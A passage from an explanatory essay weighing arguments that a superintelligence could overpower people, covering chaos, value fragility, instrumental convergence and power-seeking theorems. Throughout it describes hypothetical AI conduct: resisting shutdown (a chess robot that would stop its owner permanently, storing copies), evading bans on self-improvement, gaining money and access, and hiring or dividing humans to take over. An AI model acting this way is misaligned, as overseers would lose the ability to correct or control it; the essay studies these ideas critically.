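| 0.1 mm | 2 |
| 0.001 mm | 4 |
| 0.0000001 mm, about the width of an atom | 8 |

Measuring a million times more precisely lets you predict only six more bounces. More intelligence doesn't help, because the missing information is about the ball's position. Weather has the same problem. Errors in the smallest swirls of air grow fastest and spread to larger ones, so meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

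But a planner often doesn't need a long forecast, because it can keep making corrections as a thermostat does. This works even in chaotic systems if the corrections are strong enough and come faster than the errors grow. It can also avoid the problem by picking up the ball and putting it where it should go.

Chaos rules out plans in which a small push today causes one particular event years later, with no chance to adjust along the way. It gives much less protection against a superintelligence that watches what happens and keeps responding.

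### Many players, and nearly all the pieces

Chess has two players, whereas a superintelligence would face billions of people, thousands of organisations and perhaps other AI systems. In chess, outnumbering a stronger player is a weak defence. More than 50,000 people voted on the moves in a 1999 game against Kasparov and lost. The Effective Altruism Forum essay's author would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero could win a hundred games against all the world's grandmasters working together before they won one.

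Those teams could add only ideas, though, because they had the same sixteen pieces as a single player. In the physical world, every ally also brings labor, machines and money, so many players acting together might be much harder to beat than one.

Humans may not act together against a superintelligence. It can trade with some of them, hire others and set rivals against each other. Hernán Cortés had perhaps a thousand Spaniards when he captured the Aztec capital in 1521, along with tens of thousands of local allies who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population, so the example is limited evidence, but it does show how a small force can win by using other people's resources.

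A superintelligence would need resources like these because it would own almost nothing at the start. People could even disconnect the buildings that housed its computers. The odds games suggest that this is a serious disadvantage, and that people could best use their lead by keeping the position simple, closing off lines of attack and taking plenty of time over decisions, as Smerdon did.

But an engine has to play on without its missing knight, whereas people are already giving AI systems money to spend, software to maintain and access to networks because it is profitable. If that continues, AI systems could control many of our resources before anyone noticed a conflict. A superintelligence might also have an advantage in speed. If it thought thousands of times faster than we do, we would be like people playing blitz, the kind of chess in which extra material has helped them least, although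 it would still need time to build factories.

### A wider board

The main reply to all these differences is that they make the game richer, which gives the stronger player more ways to win. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests comparing noughts and crosses with chess, which leaves much more room for skill, and with Go, which leaves even more. The physical world offers far more options than any of these games, so if the pattern holds, a superintelligence should have an even greater advantage there.

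A superintelligence could also change the game itself, which Stockfish can't do. A general system that was losing at chess might edit the file that stores the position, or pay the opponent to resign. Outside chess, the most important moves of this kind are inventions. Chess players know every piece that can appear on the board, but an army may face a weapon it didn't know was possible.

Smerdon's match supports this reply, because his whole strategy was to narrow the game. But the reply claims too much if it treats every extra option as an advantage for the machine. New options help a player only if that player's skill extends to them. People can also change the game, and they would move first, for example by keeping a system off the internet or having other systems check its work.

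Physics also limits what a superintelligence could do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that any machine must obey the conservation of energy and would need an energy industry fed by sources such as sunlight, wind or nuclear fuel. Its author expects a superintelligence's inventions to look familiar, just as AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had played for centuries. But that familiarity would not protect people, who can recognise a better power station or weapon without being able to match it. AlphaZero likewise beat Stockfish with moves that experts could mostly understand.

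### Does skill run out?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the physical world rewards skill as chess does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they treat AI as a tool like electricity or the internet and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They think we should ask about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but far more power, because of their tools and institutions. AI could add to that power, and people could still decide how much of it an AI system holds.

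"AI as Normal Technology" argues that chess is unusual because human limits matter a great deal in it, so a machine can far outperform us. In other tasks, it argues, people are already close to the best possible performance because the outcome otherwise depends on chance. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at two such tasks, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests.

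Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI forecasting skill to level off at about the level of the best people. Recent results cast some doubt on this prediction but do not clearly refute it. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people who have an outstanding record of prediction. The superforecasters' average squared error was 0.081, and the best model's was 0.101. A straight-line projection had the models catching up around November 2026. To refute the prediction, models would have to become much better than the best people, not just match them.

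*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, though the methods that worked best also made their statements less accurate. As with Leela, training for the particular contest helped a lot. But changing someone's opinion on a political issue is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests, so this prediction is also still open.

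The year's clearest evidence against the idea that chess is a rare exception comes from mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which calculations are hard to approximate, which OpenAI released that month. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The best mathematicians had worked on the first problem for years and the second for more than a century, and they were evidently nowhere near the limit of what was possible.

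Yet mathematics resembles chess in one important way, because a computer can easily check whether an attempt succeeded. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). With checking this easy, an AI system can make an enormous number of attempts and keep the ones that work.

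Laboratory work is slower than computation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the system does. Finding out will take experiments. AI has also been of limited help to people doing laboratory work, at least with older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial in which some of 153 beginners had AI help in a real laboratory. It found no significant difference between those with and without AI help in how many completed a core set of tasks.

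AI has done very well on the roads, but it took a long time. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure. Roads always produce situations that weren't in the training data, and no program can certify a car's driving the way Lean certifies a proof.

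Many of the tasks in a takeover would be like those in the laboratory or on the road, but some would be closer to mathematics because a superintelligence could quickly check whether it had succeeded. It could tell right away whether a program ran or a stolen password worked. It could get very good at such tasks long before it mastered the slow ones, and then use the money and access it gained to get people to do the rest for pay.

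## Why would strong pursuit of an imperfect goal harm people?

Being outmatched by a superintelligence would matter to people only if it steered towards something bad for them. According to Premise 4, its goals would differ from ours, but people's goals also differ, and we mostly manage to live together. So the argument needs a reason to expect that a superintelligence's different goals would lead to serious harm.

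Stuart Russell gave one reason in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. He wrote that when a goal depends on only some features of the world, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". A navigation app that ranks routes only by driving time will send lorries past a primary school to save ten seconds, because the ranking doesn't include danger to children.

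Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since cancer kills a person every 3.5 seconds. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours so that it can test the compounds on everybody. This is the fastest way to find a cure, and the request did not include keeping people healthy in the meantime.

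Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, makes a stronger claim, that losing just one part of human values could make the whole future worthless. Suppose a powerful mind had all our values except our dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Or suppose it valued the feelings people enjoy but didn't care whether they matched anything real. It might feel forever that it had just made a great discovery, without discovering anything. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

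Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily see endless repetition as pointless, because boredom is a peculiarity of how people evolved. He thinks most possible optimisers would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. He hopes for a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, so he denies being narrow-minded about alien ways of life. But he expects something much duller if nobody passes human values on.

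### A worked example

To see how the harm arises, suppose a system divides ten units of land between x, which it is trying to maximise, and y, which it ignores. People need both, and the true value of a split is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, an extra unit of either good adds less value the more of it people already have, and having almost none of either is terrible.

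| x (the system's score) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | -2.30 |

If the system starts at (2, 8), it does some good at first because x is scarce, so anyone who tested it at this stage would see good results. It starts doing harm once it passes the even split, although its own score keeps rising. The last step in the table raises x by only 11% but lowers the true value by 4.5. Each further tenfold cut in y lowers the true value by about another 2.3, so it can fall without limit.

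This result depends on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the example | Final split (x, y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | no lower limit |
| x and y each have a separate budget of 5 | (5, 5) | 3.22 |
| The system stops when x reaches 6 | (6, 4) | 3.18 |
| The system maximises ln x + 0.9 ln y | (5.26, 4.74) | 3.22 |
| The system maximises ln x + 0.1 ln y | (9.09, 0.91) | 2.11 |
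| The system maximises ln x + 0.01 ln y | (9.90, 0.10) | -0.02 |
| The system maximises x + 0.9y | (10, 0) | no lower limit |

If x and y had separate budgets, producing more x would not reduce y. The harm therefore requires that the system and people compete for the same resources (premise 5) and that y is no use for producing x. A commenter under *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it, so something can be plentiful even if nobody is aiming for it. A machine that depended on human workers would keep them fed, but only while it needed them.

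A stopping point also prevents the harm, but a modest target may not make a system stop. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's claim holds when a system only has to bring its variables to ordinary values, though its title suggests that this may also be dangerous. A system told to make exactly a hundred widgets could keep using resources to become more certain that it had made a hundred, by recounting them, guarding them and building spares.

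In the last four rows, the system's goal gives y some weight. If that goal has the same logarithmic shape as people's, they lose almost nothing at a weight of 0.9 and still get a tolerable result at 0.1. But with the goal x + 0.9y, a unit of x always counts for more than a unit of y, however little y is left, so the system puts everything into x. In this example, getting the weight exactly right matters less than whether the system's goal heavily penalizes running out of y.

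### When is the harm certain?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this reasoning into a theorem. In their model, people care about several goods and always prefer more of each, but a physical limit forces trade-offs between them. A robot's goal includes only some of these goods, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

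If the robot settles on a final state, every good missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If an omitted good were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal. That would raise its score, so it could not have been at its best state.

That may not be a disaster, since the minimum might be quite comfortable. The main theorem adds a condition for disaster, which is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted good can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete goal will eventually push people below any given level of value, however low. This is true whichever optimisation method the robot uses. If the condition fails, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete goal to the limit without keeping people below some level.

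The paper's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and a healthy community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, it ends up with 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. This 29% loss is bad but hardly catastrophic. It is limited because pushing variety below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The harm from omitting a good therefore depends a lot on how low that good can fall, and goods such as breathable air can fall very low.

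A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which accepted the paper, objected to its use of additive separability, calling it "an incredibly strong assumption". Additive separability means that each good adds to the total independently of the others. The main theorem in the published version doesn't need this assumption, which is used only in a simpler test for whether the theorem applies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the harm. If the robot can leave every omitted good unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain for people. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list the omitted goods. People can also keep updating the goal. At each step they tell the robot to increase the goods they currently care about most, and they change the list before the robot overshoots. In the worked example, they would switch the goal from x to y at about the even split.

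Updating works only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the updates. It is reasonable to expect this of today's software, but people can't correct the system described in premise 3.

### Nothing left out, but the weights are wrong

A system's goal could include everything people care about and still lead to harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies a system that values the same goods as people but trades them off differently. If people value 2a + b and the system values a + 2b, it will favour b where they would have favoured a. A restaurant's AI that values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction could still serve as many terrible meals as possible if it gives too much weight to the number.

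They prove that this danger depends on the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can have more of one good without having less of another. Every point on the frontier is the maximum of some goal that rises with every good, so maximizing the worst such goal takes people to the worst point on the frontier. In the worked example, the goal x + 0.9y leads to that worst point, (10, 0).

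Cross and colleagues also consider a goal that passes a test because it matches ours in nearly every state of the world. At a railway junction with two switches, people rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the setting that makes two trains crash. A system could give the first three settings the same ratings but rate the crash 1. An optimiser chooses whatever it rates highest, so it will choose the crash, the one setting it rates wrongly. The researchers prove that, in smoothly varying worlds, some catastrophic goal will pass any test of this kind, however strict.

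But they show only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they admit that the goal in their proof is not very natural. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the paper, adds that some of the worst goals are ruled out if the system's ratings are close to ours for every possible state. For example, if ratings run from 0 to 1 and the system is never off by more than 0.05, it can overrate its own choice and underrate ours by at most 0.05 each, so we lose at most 0.1. According to the account, it is doubtful that anyone could guarantee such close agreement everywhere.

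Another possible remedy is to build systems that don't maximise their goal. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options. If every split in the worked example is equally likely, a quantilizer that ranks options only by x would pick an x between 9 and 10, and the true value would average 1.25. People would still be worse off than at the start, but far better off than under a maximiser.

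### How close is close enough?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that small differences in values may not matter much. People disagree with one another even after long reflection, so human values are more like a region than a single point. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse for you, on average, than another person in charge. Showing that engineers can't align AI perfectly therefore doesn't show that it would harm people, because nobody knows how close to human values an AI's values need to be.

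Grace also objects to Yudkowsky calling human values "fragile", because his examples set one part of them to zero, which is a very large change. By that standard human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI systems that have learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as somebody writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Writing values down that way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

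This is a good objection to the early examples, and the worked example partly supports it. A weight of 0.9 did almost no harm when the system's goal had the right shape. But producing a typical face is different from searching for the highest-scoring one. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that networks trained to recognise objects would score very highly. They found images that the networks labelled with great confidence but people could not recognise as anything. A network can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still be badly wrong about the strange ones a search finds. If a superintelligence searches among futures unlike anything in its training, its learned values could fail in the same way.

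Grace could not think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asked what one would look like. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a possible example, in which a system slightly values something that was only supposed to be useful, much as a person saving for retirement can end up unable to spend any of the money. In the paper's main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, M, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the wait is a hundred steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/100 per step. If the system also gets M/20 for each step it spends at a stage on the way, it earns more by staying there and never reaching the goal. An error only a twentieth the size of the real reward completely changes what the system does.

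Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information people would have to supply to make a goal safe. They assume that designers fix the goal in advance and that it ranks only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their lower limit is

bits of information ≥ D / p

where p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. D measures how far a safe result is above what people would get if the system optimised an arbitrary goal. Dividing by p makes the number much larger, because one example of a good outcome is little use if the system can't achieve it. The designers have to supply a long list of alternatives.

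They suggest that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But nobody has measured D or p, and less extreme values give much smaller results. On a scale where 1 is the best, suppose 0.5 counts as safe, an arbitrary goal scores 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is far less than the amount of text language models train on.

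The theorem also assumes that the system can't use what it learns about how good one outcome is to judge any other. In a second version, the system can generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous. But Grace's point about faces is that machine learning generalises well.

They are more convincing when they argue that the danger comes from capability. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit it. They also prove that a system with even a little information about what people want can do better than one with none, provided it doesn't optimise too hard. The system in the worked example likewise helped people until it reached the even split.

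### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

The argument so far assumes that the system's goal stays fixed while its abilities grow. In the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that this relies on two meanings of "intelligence". They say the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, the ability to think about anything, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

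Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a machine whose goal is to win at Go. According to the usual argument, it could work out that bribing its opponent, staying switched on and dominating the world would all improve its chances. But apparently it could never consider whether stabbing its opponent would be wrong, or whether some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it strange that a machine could be general enough to have the first set of thoughts but not the second. They conclude only that this argument fails to show that AI is dangerous, not that AI is safe.

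Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis doesn't stop a machine from considering anything. A machine could understand that stabbing people is wrong and still not care. Even if moral facts exist and a superintelligence would discover them, it might use them to predict what people will do but see no reason to change its goal.

One critic offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a mathematical description of an extremely intelligent agent whose goal would never change, though the agent would need too much computing power to build. Müller and Cannon answered that it can't reason about its goals at all, so it isn't general in their sense. But premise 3 doesn't require that ability. To overpower people, a system has to predict and plan well about many subjects, including people, but it doesn't have to be open to persuasion about its goals.

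Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis can't show that a real superintelligence would keep its original goal, and some systems might revise theirs. But a system that reflects on its goals won't necessarily end up with ours, just as a Chinese nationalist and an American nationalist could both become much wiser without either changing sides. Timing also matters, because a machine might rightly question the importance of Go only after it had used up the Earth.

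### Is knowing what people value enough?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. But a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. The argument depends on a much worse kind of misalignment, and Thorstad describes two kinds that would be enough. In catastrophic underweighting, a system gives far too little weight to the harm of some ways of taking power from people. In rapid swamping, a system counts that harm but values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

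Thorstad thinks the usual examples are far less harmful than this. One program, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys as well as open chests, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. These were simple systems with little understanding of what people wanted. Thorstad gave Russell's cancer problem to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, telling it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

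The standard reply is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A con artist has to understand what victims care about in order to take their money. GPT-4o's answers show that it can identify the reply people would approve of, but they are much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to carry out the plan.

A language model has already learned most human values from what people have written, so engineers don't have to list them. This weakens Russell's and Yudkowsky's examples, which are most convincing if someone has to write down every value and is bound to forget one. Engineers still have to train the system to act on those values, including in situations that didn't come up in training. MIRI's comparison with evolution illustrates this problem, since people know what evolution selected them for and use contraception anyway.

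Rapid swamping also becomes easier as a system grows more capable. Suppose a system loses a million points for taking power from people and gains one point for every tonne of whatever it wants. It leaves people in charge while a takeover would gain it only a thousand tonnes, but once a takeover would gain it two million, taking over scores higher, even though its values haven't changed. This happens with any finite penalty if the points for extra tonnes have no limit and the system can obtain enough tonnes. It doesn't happen if the points level off below a million, or if the goal rules out taking power however large the gain. Thorstad's objection still applies, because nobody has shown that training tends to produce goals of the dangerous shape.

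## Why would systems with different goals all want resources and power?

In the example of the divided land, the system harmed people only because it used the ten units of land they needed. Premise 5 gives a reason to expect such competition in the real world. If almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and control over events, then two systems with entirely different goals would both want the land. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this premise in words, and other researchers have since tried to prove parts of it.

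### Five shared goals

The argument for each of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list is short. A system that stays in existence can keep working towards its final goal, and one that keeps its present goal will go on pursuing it. Better thinking leads to better plans, better technology produces more of the desired result from the same materials, and more resources let the system do more of whatever it is trying to do.

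The arguments suggest that a system with a narrow enough goal might act quite drastically. If Omohundro's chess robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, hiding the plug would only work temporarily, so his post on Self-Aware Systems concludes that the robot would want to stop the owner permanently. The robot values playing chess and gives no negative weight to murder. It would also have reason to store copies of itself in several places, since damage usually affects only one place.

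Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. A faster algorithm helps the system for the rest of its existence, so the system has a lot to gain from getting around the ban. If its designers made it unwilling to edit its own code, it might build a second program to do the improved calculations.

There are exceptions to most of these goals. A piece of software may have no reason to preserve a particular copy of itself, as long as some copy has the same goal. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goal and promote somebody's products. It might also make keeping its promises a final goal, in a way that others can check, so that they trust it enough to make deals. Bostrom points out that intelligence also uses resources, and is of little use to a system that can get good advice from others. He gives the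 example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

### Why a system might never have enough

People often gather far more wealth than they need to live, partly to gain status and friends. Bostrom thinks a machine with no such social motives would still have reason to gather more than the computers it needed to run on, because the value of resources depends on what their owner can do with them. With sufficiently advanced technology, a system could turn matter and energy into almost anything that served its goal. If it ran out of direct uses, it could build more computers to improve its plans, or more backups and defences to protect what it had.

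Even a system that cares about only one small place could use resources from elsewhere. If its goal concerned only a single garden, it could still turn matter from other planets into computers that work out the best possible arrangement of the garden, and into defences that keep everyone else out.

Expanding would also become easier. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, spacecraft that can repair and copy themselves. A system would need to build only one successful probe, whose copies could eventually reach a large part of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each additional planet did very little to advance the system's goals.

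Impatience would not necessarily stop a system from sending out probes to gather resources. Suppose it gives anything that happens a century from now a thousandth of the weight it gives to the present. The resources gained from a probe launched in a century would then count for a thousandth as much as those from a probe launched today, but so would the resources used to launch it. If the launch would be worthwhile today, it would still be worthwhile then.

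A superintelligence would probably acquire the Earth's matter early because it is the nearest large supply. Acquiring resources early gives the system longer to use them, lets it use them to obtain more, and keeps them from rivals.

Bostrom claims only that a very wide range of goals would lead to unlimited expansion if the superintelligence had no serious rivals and could expand with little effort. A system with poor technology might find that collecting more matter wasn't worth the effort. One that arrived late might find that others had already taken everything within reach. Bostrom also admits that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

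### Why a modest goal can still call for more

Like the system told to make exactly a hundred widgets, a system with any small goal may keep working to become more certain of success. In Bostrom's example, the goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose the system scores 1 if there are 32 paperclips that meet the specifications and 0 otherwise. After making them, it estimates a 1% chance that it made a mistake, so its expected score is 0.99. If each inspection cuts that chance by 90%, the expected score rises to 0.999, then 0.9999, and so on.

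The gains from further inspection shrink quickly but never reach zero. A system that always chooses the highest expected score will therefore keep inspecting its paperclips, and acquiring better equipment to do so, unless something else would raise its score more.

This result holds only if inspections don't lower the system's score. If each one subtracted a millionth of a point, the system would stop after the fourth, because the fifth would add only 0.0000009. So even a tiny penalty can limit how far a system goes in pursuing a modest goal. But the penalty has to be part of the system's own score, and a score that counts only paperclips doesn't subtract anything for electricity that people could have used for something else.

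A designer could also build a system that accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. With a threshold of 0.99, the paperclip system could stop at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that this is reliably safe. The system could also pass the threshold by building a more powerful system that maximises the score and giving it the job.

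### Counting the goals

So far, the claim that almost any goal would lead a system to want resources and power has rested on examples, and a skeptic could answer with different examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to count goals instead.

They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. In each state the system chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the system collects that number each time it is in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

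A goal in this model is a reward function, so researchers can hold the world fixed, change the goal and see what the optimal policy does. The main theorem is about completely patient systems, which maximize only their long-run average reward.

In a simple example, a robot at a junction can turn left and shut down for good (outcome A), or turn right into a corridor from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. A patient robot gives no weight to the short time it spends at the junction or in the corridor, so its choice depends only on how it ranks the four outcomes. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings.

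| Best outcome | Number of rankings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| A (shutdown) | 6 | left |
| B | 6 | right |
| C | 6 | right |
| D | 6 | right |

The robot should turn right under 18 of the 24 rankings, and left under the six that put shutdown first. This is because three of the four outcomes are on the right, and it doesn't depend on the robot fearing shutdown. If there were 999 outcomes on the right, the robot should turn that way under 999 of every 1,000 rankings.

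Nobody could count every goal in a realistic environment, so Turner and colleagues use a matching argument. Any ranking that puts A first favours turning left, and swapping A with B turns it into one that puts B first and favours turning right. Different rankings stay different after the swap, so each ranking that favours left is matched with its own ranking that favours right. At least as many rankings therefore favour right as favour left. Here more of them favour right, because the rankings that put C or D first also do so and aren't matched with any that favour left.

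The general theorem applies this to a choice between two groups of long-run futures, where a future might be staying in one state or going round a cycle of states. It requires the larger group to contain a copy of the smaller, so that swapping some states turns every future in the smaller group into one in the larger. Reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way then produces at least as many goals that favour the larger group as goals that favour the smaller one.

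This guarantee is weaker than the three quarters in the example, where the ratio was three to one because the right-hand side contained three copies of A. Turner and colleagues thought more complicated environments would probably produce stronger tendencies, but did not prove it in this paper.

A system that has shut down can't reach any other state, so the theorem implies that most goals favour avoiding shutdown whenever the system could end up in several other states. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, going left gets the player killed by a ghost, while going right keeps thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions favour going right, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. Keeping options open can also make a system careful. A robot crossing a room would usually avoid breaking a vase because it can't undo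 the damage.

### From options to power

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well a system could do starting from it, averaged over many possible goals. A person with money can pursue most goals more easily, and a person in handcuffs can pursue hardly any. Suppose the reward for each outcome in the junction example is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down gets 0.5 on average, because it can only get the reward for A. A robot in the corridor can choose the highest of three rewards, which averages 0.75.

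The more powerful position is not always better for most goals. The paper describes a small environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the second move is better for two thirds of goals because gaining the extra power is a detour for them. Power averages how well a system could do across goals, so a large gain for a minority of goals can outweigh a small loss for the rest.

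Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended this work in a 2022 paper, as did Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the original theorem and both later papers support the claim that systems would keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but don't show that they would pursue power.

Turner and colleagues likewise say that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Their theorems cover systems that behave perfectly and can see the whole state of the world, whereas real systems learn imperfect behaviour from partial information. The theorems also rely on counting possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. The researchers only conjecture that such systems would collect resources at other agents' expense.

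### Why indifference is no protection

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put resources into the model directly. They divide the universe into regions, one of which could represent the place where people live. At each step, the system chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and the system can move resources between regions. At the end, it gets a score for the state of each region, and it tries to maximize the total. The system is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score.

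A "cheap lunch" is a plan that gives back all the resources it borrows and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they take energy to make but later produce more than they took. Suppose a system is indifferent to what happens in a region, but a cheap lunch there would provide extra resources that let it do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from that region.

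The proof assumes that the system can score higher elsewhere by taking the region's resources than it could without them. Taking them doesn't lower its score for the region itself, because that score is the same whatever happens there. So a plan that takes nothing from the region can't be optimal.

A system that cares a little about the region where people live would still take the resources there. Suppose it gets a point for each paperclip, and could make 100 using resources from elsewhere or 150 if it also used the region's. If the condition of the region can change its score by at most 30 points, it will take the region's resources, because it gains 50 points and loses at most 30. If the condition of the region could change its score by 60 points, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the system takes them.

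These theorems show that the system would take something, but not how much. To show how much, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The system can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

Suppose the system's own region is 000, the people's region is 101, and the system gives no weight to the people's region. If it uses only its own region, it can burn one bit to change another into a 1 and score 1. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can change all three of its own and score 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the system will burn every bit, or all but one, in a region it gives no weight to, as long as the other regions start with enough 0s.

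A system that cares about a region may also change it. If the system values 1s equally in both regions, every optimal plan either burns the 0 in the people's region or changes it to a 1. That is bad for the people if they value the pattern 101. They are safe in this world only if the system values the same patterns they do.

Cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so others had argued that a superintelligence would cooperate with people. In the model, the system trades only while trade brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trading with people could be the best option for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

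They also argue that the abundance of resources in space wouldn't stop a superintelligence from taking ours, because a system in this model can take from several regions at once. The region where people live is safe only if stripping it would use up more resources than it yields. They doubt that this is true of the Earth, where each square metre of land gets roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

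Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the mathematics is easy and that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument convincing. But the model makes clear that his conclusion requires a system that maximises a score, knows what its actions will do and gets no benefit from people living as they wish. The model is less useful for the other shared goals. The system stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death or self-improvement only crudely.

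### What counts as more power?

Both sets of theorems make specific assumptions about the world and the form a goal can take. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result. In the paper's model, a system faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The system gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and always acts to maximize expected value.

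Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries that a system can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of rain and a 40% chance of sun. Because we don't know the system's goal, Tarsney treats it as random. The random process favours no outcome over any other and could produce any goal, except that it will almost certainly not produce one that values all outcomes equally.

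Tarsney proves a different result for each of four definitions of when one range of lotteries is wider than another.

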